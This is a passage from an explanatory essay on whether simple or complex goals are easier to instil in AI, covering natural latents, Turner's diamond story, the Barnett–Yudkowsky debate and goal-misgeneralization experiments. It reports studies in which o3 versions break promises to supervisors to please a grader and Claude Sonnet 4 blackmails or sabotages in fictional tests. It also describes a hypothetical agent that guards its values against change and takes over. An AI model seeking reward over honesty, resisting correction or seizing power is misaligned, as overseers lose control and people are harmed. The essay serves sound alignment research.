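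This works well for the imitation diamonds. Suppose all of plan B's stones are alike and the AI tests one, using a test the person believes is wrong once in 10,000 uses. The test indicates that the stone isn't diamond. Under the person's prior, the chance that it is diamond falls from 95% to about 0.2%, and plan B's expected total falls from 950 to about 2. The AI now prefers plan A without having translated "diamond" into another model. But the person's prior has to include some view of what the test result means, and someone who had never heard of atoms might have none.

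Human beliefs are also often irrational, so an earlier, similar proposal by Demski met a lot of resistance. His answer is to use the prior that people would endorse on reflection. This seems better than copying their actual beliefs, but it requires the designers to specify what counts as good reflection.

Demski later described the same idea from the point of view of the person being helped. People talk about depression as one hidden condition, though many psychologists think it is a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI might model all the symptoms and have no variable for depression. Demski suggests that it use models that people believe track depression well. It shouldn't fall back on their cruder model or aim to convince them that they are cured. You might trust a brilliant psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed someone is over your own, even if you couldn't follow their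 theory. The AI's estimate should correlate with the truth, as the person understands it, because an AI that aimed for a correlation with the person's own estimate could get it by fooling them. An AI could also gain trust it doesn't deserve, and Demski treats manipulation as a further problem to solve.

Kosoy's alternative turns the person's model into a coarse outline that many detailed theories can fill in. The outline has a set of states, a reward r for each state, and rules for how states change that are deliberately left partly open. Each hypothesis about the world is a more detailed model that comes with a map ι from its own states to states of the outline, and the map has to respect the way both models change over time. The reward for a detailed state s is then

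reward(s) = r(ι(s))

For diamond, the outline might record little more than how much diamond there is. One hypothesis could describe atoms and another quantum fields, and each would have its own map. An agent like this could change its theory of physics without losing its goal, which AIXI-atomic couldn't do. Kosoy also argues that an AI with the person's prior could do better than the person because it has different senses and tools, including a programmable computer that gives it a richer set of hypotheses.

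But the outline never changes, so if it requires ghosts to always exist, every hypothesis has to contain something that fills their role. Kosoy also leaves open what to expect when two hypotheses predict the same observations but differ on what is hidden. The thousand imitations are an example until someone tests them, because a hypothesis that maps them to diamond predicts the same appearances as one that doesn't.

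### Finding a concept and caring about it

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, questioned whether finding the right variables would be hard. He argued that a very capable AI would probably understand what people mean by their words, so a person could pick out a concept by describing it in English. Making the AI care about the concept once someone has found it would be a separate problem, which Ngo called the "motivation problem." If you talk to an alien about happiness until you both mean the same thing by the word, the alien may still not care whether people are happy. This difficulty is very different from the one raised by a child's belief in ghosts.

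Wentworth replied that even if the right variables exist somewhere in the AI, people need to know which ones they are or have some other way to aim a training signal at them. Suppose an AI learns to maximize how often someone presses a button, and that person promises to press it in exchange for a design for a fusion generator. Even if the AI knows exactly what the person wants, it will still be willing to supply a design whose side effects they won't notice until after they press the button.

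Ngo's distinction seems useful, and Wentworth's example partly supports it, because the AI in the example has the concept but lacks the motive. But Wentworth is right that a concept inside an AI is no use to a designer who can't refer to it. He counts the pointers problem as solved once an AI that followed the specification would do what the designer meant. Getting an AI to follow the specification is a further step. On this reading, an English sentence might be a good pointer for an AI that already follows instructions but a poor one for an AI whose only goal is to get the button pressed.

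### Do different minds share concepts?

Wentworth hopes that translation will often be possible because different minds tend to form the same concepts. This is his natural abstraction hypothesis. In a set of slides, he explains that an abstraction summarizes the information about one chunk of the world that is relevant far away from it, and that many kinds of mind should arrive at about the same summaries. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes working toward an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could find the abstractions in any environment and write them in a standard format.

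Some everyday evidence favors the hypothesis. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of picking out possible meanings before they hear it. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that a translation has to exist under two conditions. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to what happens in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but each may explain what happens with a different latent variable Λ.

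- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent satisfies both. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good approximate example. You can estimate it from any sizable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in a distant one.

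If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies at least mediation, then Alice's is a function of Bob's, meaning it can be worked out from his. Alice's latent can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is information they share. Bob's latent must contain all the information they share, because otherwise X₁ would still help predict X₂ once Bob's latent was known.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Alice's latent satisfies mediation and is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's whatever latent he uses, then hers must be natural. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determines it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too.

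The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly, and each part of the world leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Either batch predicts the other's majority to within 0.058 bits on average, so the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

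The first half of the argument needs only redundancy on Alice's side, so it is easy to apply to diamonds. Let X₁ and X₂ be the atomic structures of two chips from the same stone. Either chip shows whether the stone is diamond. Therefore, if an AI's latent explains everything the chips have in common, it must contain enough information to tell diamond from an imitation, so a function like T exists.

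But the person in the example sees only how the stones look. Let X₁ and X₂ be two photographs of one of plan B's stones. All the stones look alike, so a photograph leaves the person 95% sure that the stone is diamond, with 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The bound is twice that, or 0.57 bits. This is more uncertainty than the person started with, so the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem helps with concepts that people can determine from things they and the AI predict alike, but the gap between estimate and truth arises where people can't do this.

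Even where a translation exists, the agents still have to do what Wentworth and Lorell call the "hard work" of figuring out which words refer to which natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell also note that a natural latent doesn't always exist.

An earlier version of the theory used "stochastic" natural latents, which are easier to look for in data but can carry irrelevant noise. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) presented a proof that a noise-free version exists whenever a noisy one does. That proof contained an invalid step, but a new proof followed in August 2026. In their end-of-year review, *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell called natural latents a "major foothold" and said they were still looking for the next one. Natural latents indicate what information a concept should carry, but they reveal much less about how a mind would represent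 it or what laws connect one concept to another.

The theory has made the least progress so far on human values. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the standard examples for being gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely anything like friendship or goodness. It proposes a list of concepts to work through, from balls, oranges and a particular dog called Fido to monogamy and consciousness, but doesn't yet do so. One reader doubted that even "chair" would qualify, because what chairs have in common is that a person can sit on them. A commenter on *The Plan* similarly worried that love and humor may come naturally only to minds built like human ones. If that's right, an AI could share people's concept of diamond and still lack many of the concepts their values depend on.

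## Does learning from data make simple and complex goals equally easy to instil?

Modern AI systems learn concepts from data, so by the time anyone trains one to pursue a goal, it already has some concept of diamond, and probably of honesty and friendship too. If designers can use these concepts as they are, a goal that would take pages to write down might be as easy to give an AI as one that takes a line.

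### A training story for diamond

Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how fairly ordinary training might produce an AI that makes a lot of diamond.

1. Designers pretrain a large network on several kinds of data, with more diamonds in it than usual. The network also learns to imitate people, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them.
2. The network now controls a robot, and the designers reward it for approaching diamonds. Its tasks get harder, from walking to a diamond to winning at chess and solving mazes, but each one ends near a diamond.
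3. The designers swap in decoys, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize the agent for approaching them.
4. The agent becomes smart enough to understand its own training. It realizes that if its values changed, there would be fewer diamonds, so it protects them.
5. It takes over the world and makes diamonds.

The AI also kills everyone. Turner accepts this for the sake of the story, because he is only asking whether designers can choose what an AI ends up making.

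The rewards strengthen whatever led the agent to the stone, and Turner expects this to be something like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it", using the concept of diamond the agent learned in pretraining. The agent would then seek out typical diamonds without anyone having to define diamond or settle questions about purity or molecular structure. Turner relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis to argue that the agent would learn this concept, and admits that a change in the agent's world-model could still cause problems. For example, a robot that values being near diamonds might discover that it is really a program running on a server farm, and it isn't obvious what "near" would mean then.

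Soares doubted that the agent would end up caring mainly about diamond. Tasks that require thinking would also reward goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The diamond rewards could lead the agent to like glitter, cut stones, or being close to diamonds, regardless of how many there are.

Correlated goals like these can matter a lot. Suppose an agent values diamond and glitter equally and has 100 units of energy. One unit makes a piece of glittering glass, and ten units make a diamond, which glitters just as much.

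| Plan | Glitter | Diamonds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All glass | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All diamond | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Half the energy on each | 55 | 5 | 60 |

An agent that maximizes the total makes no diamonds. It would switch to diamonds only if it valued them more than nine times as much as glitter.

Turner agreed that correlated goals were one of the main ways the story could fail, but thought fairly simple measures might prevent it. He also expected an agent's different values to bargain, each getting the resources that suited it best. In the table, splitting the energy evenly produces five of the ten possible diamonds. The same split across a whole galaxy would produce an enormous amount of diamond, but still only half the maximum.

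Soares also thought it very hard to predict what such an agent would want after examining its own values. A person may love mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet decide after thinking it over that the unease matters more. Turner replied that an agent that decides mostly by counting diamonds would reject any plan that leads to fewer of them, including a plan to change its own values. That seems right if the agent already strongly values actual diamond when it starts to reflect, but Soares doubted that training would produce such an agent. Turner agreed that the process of reflection looked sensitive and wanted a mathematical theory of it.

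Soares and Turner also disagreed about the target. Soares thinks the original problem matters because solving it would teach people how to aim a mind at a target in general. They would learn less from an AI that made a decent amount of diamond but spent much of its resources on other things. Turner had not claimed to solve that problem. He considers a pure diamond maximizer "anti-natural" and thinks MIRI chose the wrong problem to work on. He thinks the equivalent for human values is an AI that really helps people, has other goals too, and isn't a perfect maximizer of anything. He expects the training story for such an AI to be harder to tell than the one about diamonds, but not fundamentally harder.

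### Asking a language model what is good

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that the complex goal had become easier to specify too. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, could judge whether an outcome was good or bad about as well as an ordinary person. People could describe an outcome to it and use the judgment it returned. Barnett distinguished this from merely understanding human values, since an AI that understood them might lie about them or stay silent. A designer who needed a long description of human values could instead write a short program that queried GPT-4 or one of its successors.

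Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences, much as Ngo had distinguished finding a concept from caring about it. He took it as given that a superintelligence would predict human judgments well. He thought the complexity of values mattered because all of it had to get into the AI's preferences. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the machine if anyone could build one but were never the main obstacle.

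Another participant pointed out that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good" is also a very short program, and nobody thinks it solves much of the alignment problem. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas designers could build a language model into the AI. That is an advantage, but it doesn't make the model's judgments more reliable.

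Soares replied that GPT-4 might know to call 911 when a woman is in labor and the car has a flat tire, but this doesn't show that it can reliably identify what is safe to optimize hard. Suppose a model scores a million plans. It scores 99.9% of them correctly, with values from 0 to 100. The other 1,000 are worthless, but the model gives some of them scores as high as 150. Someone who checks ten plans at random has about a 99% chance of finding no mistakes, but an AI that picks the highest-scoring plan out of the million will pick a worthless one.

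Barnett thought this standard was too demanding. Yudkowsky had described the missing information in his essays as the judgments an ordinary person would make, and GPT-4 could nearly match those. Soares answered that ordinary people can't directly write down a goal that is safe to optimize either, but that careful people could do it indirectly, by having the goal refer to whatever they would conclude after enough thought. He added that specifying values isn't all that hard if this indirect method works, and that most of the difficulty lies in getting an AI to aim at anything. This concedes a good deal about specification, but he would still refer the AI to careful people rather than to a language model's picture of them, because small flaws in the picture could lead to large differences in the result.

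Much of the exchange was about what Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed earlier. Barnett quoted talks from 2016 and 2017 that treated choosing the right objective as a serious difficulty. Yudkowsky said he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict human judgments, and Soares cited an old paper of his that distinguished understanding what designers intend from acting on it. Barnett had never disputed either point. The quotations are consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares having expected that it would be hard to state the right goal and also hard to get an AI to adopt it.

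Joe Carlsmith, replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, questions whether AI needs values that are safe to optimize very hard. He accepts the fragility thesis for an AI that pursues long-term goals very hard, but he thinks designers should aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses chances to seize power. He thinks the motive to refuse could tolerate some error, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use without agreeing with people about every picture. He still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such refusals from AI that is smarter than people and has strange motives.

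### Twenty bits for either goal

Turner and Barnett both replace a written description with a concept that a model has already learned. Suppose a definition of diamond takes 800 bits and a description of human values takes 8,000. If a model has learned about a million concepts, a designer could number them and pick any one with 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

| Goal | Written from scratch | Picked from about a million learned concepts |
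|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 800 bits | 20 bits |
| Human good | 8,000 bits | 20 bits |

The complexity of human values is still there, but training has already stored it in the model. The calculation assumes three things:

- the model has the concept
- the concept is accurate enough to optimize for
- designers can make it the agent's goal

A model that has learned from enough text and pictures very probably has a concept of diamond, but it may not have a single concept of human good. If a designer had to combine 50 concepts, naming them could take up to 1,000 bits, and the rules for weighing them against one another would take more. Naming diamond would still take 20 bits, so the simple goal would regain its advantage.

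The example of the million plans casts doubt on accuracy under optimization. Turner argues that an agent wouldn't look for ways to fool its own concept of diamond. People who value time with friends don't try to trick themselves into believing that their friends are there, because they can foresee that they would really be alone. This is a good answer to the worry about deliberate self-deception. But the AI in the example finds mistakes without looking for them, because it searches for high scores and the mistakes have the highest ones. Turner accepts that an agent might do a little of this by accident.

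Even if the concept is accurate, the number it produces is useless unless designers can make the AI pursue it. Yudkowsky objected to Barnett that nobody can plug a function directly into an AI's motives. The function needs a physical form, such as a person who presses a button, and the AI could seize that as AIXI might seize its webcam. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control, because judging work is usually easier than doing it and supervisors can get help from other software.

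Learning from data also makes rival goals easier to specify. "Glittering stones" and "whatever the grader approves of" each take 20 bits to specify in the same model, so the intended goal's short specification gives it no advantage over them. One commenter on the Barnett dispute made this point, saying that what matters is how complex the intended goal is compared with the unintended ones. An AI that picked one of the million concepts at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of picking diamond, even though diamond is simple.

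### What training has produced so far

The experiments below show how an agent can learn a different goal from the one its designers intended, though none of them tests a diamond maximizer. The oldest uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs from left to right past monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

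Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that ignored the coin and only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent was hardly better at reaching coins.

Getting a coin is about as simple as a goal can be, so a short description isn't enough to make a goal easy to instil. But these agents learned from the game's pixels alone. They had no concept of a coin from earlier training, and Turner's story depends on the agent already having a concept of its goal.

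Armstrong and colleagues then used a proprietary algorithm to compare images from the new levels with the rewards in the old ones. It produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right end. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture of each, and that choice provided one bit of information. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, without that bit, got it in 65.42%. This resembles a small-scale version of the 20-bit calculation, because the algorithm had already narrowed the goals to two and the designers could train the agent on whichever one the person picked.

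More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Other tasks needed more variety. In a maze where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until training had placed the cheese across a fairly large area.

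Turner's decoys serve the same purpose as the moved coins. A sapphire separates "approach diamonds" from "approach gems", because the two rules lead to different actions. But no decoy can separate "approach diamonds" from "do whatever earns reward" as long as the designers reward only diamonds, because both rules then lead to the same action every time. Turner answers that the agent would come to value diamonds before it knew anything about its training, and that any value it later placed on reward would stay fairly weak.

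Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell two such motives apart in language models. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that had no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by using a certain tool, and the copies had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

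| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a similar test on trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also sided more with the grader as training went on. They changed much less when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership. The trend was clear on average over 14 sets of coding tasks, but weak or mixed on some of them.

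The method works only if a model's concept of a grader matches the one in the documents. Højmark and colleagues checked this on models they had trained to please one known party. The method usually identified the right party, but it did poorly for the model trained to please users. On the whole, the results count against Turner's expectation that reward would remain a weak motive. They don't refute his account, because nobody had given o3 a single strong goal early and then built the rest of its training around that goal.

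In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on something closer to the complex goal. They gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 fictional situations in which it could serve its assigned aims by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of them. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing in very similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) brought it to about 1%.

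Just 3 million tokens of quite different conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, worked equally well. This training also led to better behavior on a broader audit than training on situations like those in the test. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act) and stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

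These results fit Carlsmith's argument about concepts and motives. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are early in training, and he thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't shape their motives through one. But 3 million tokens is far more information than 20 bits, so getting a model to act on a concept evidently takes much more than naming it. What the model learned was also partly tied to the name Claude, since Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario wasn't called that. And good behavior in these tests could have more than one motive. The late version of o3 usually kept its promise too, as long as it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

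Training instilled Claude's ethics more successfully than it instilled the goal of getting the coin in CoinRun, even though ethics is far more complex. Pretraining could explain the difference, since Claude started with the relevant concepts and the CoinRun agents didn't. A fairer comparison would be to train separate copies of the same pretrained model toward diamond and toward human good, then test how well each goal held up under hard optimization.
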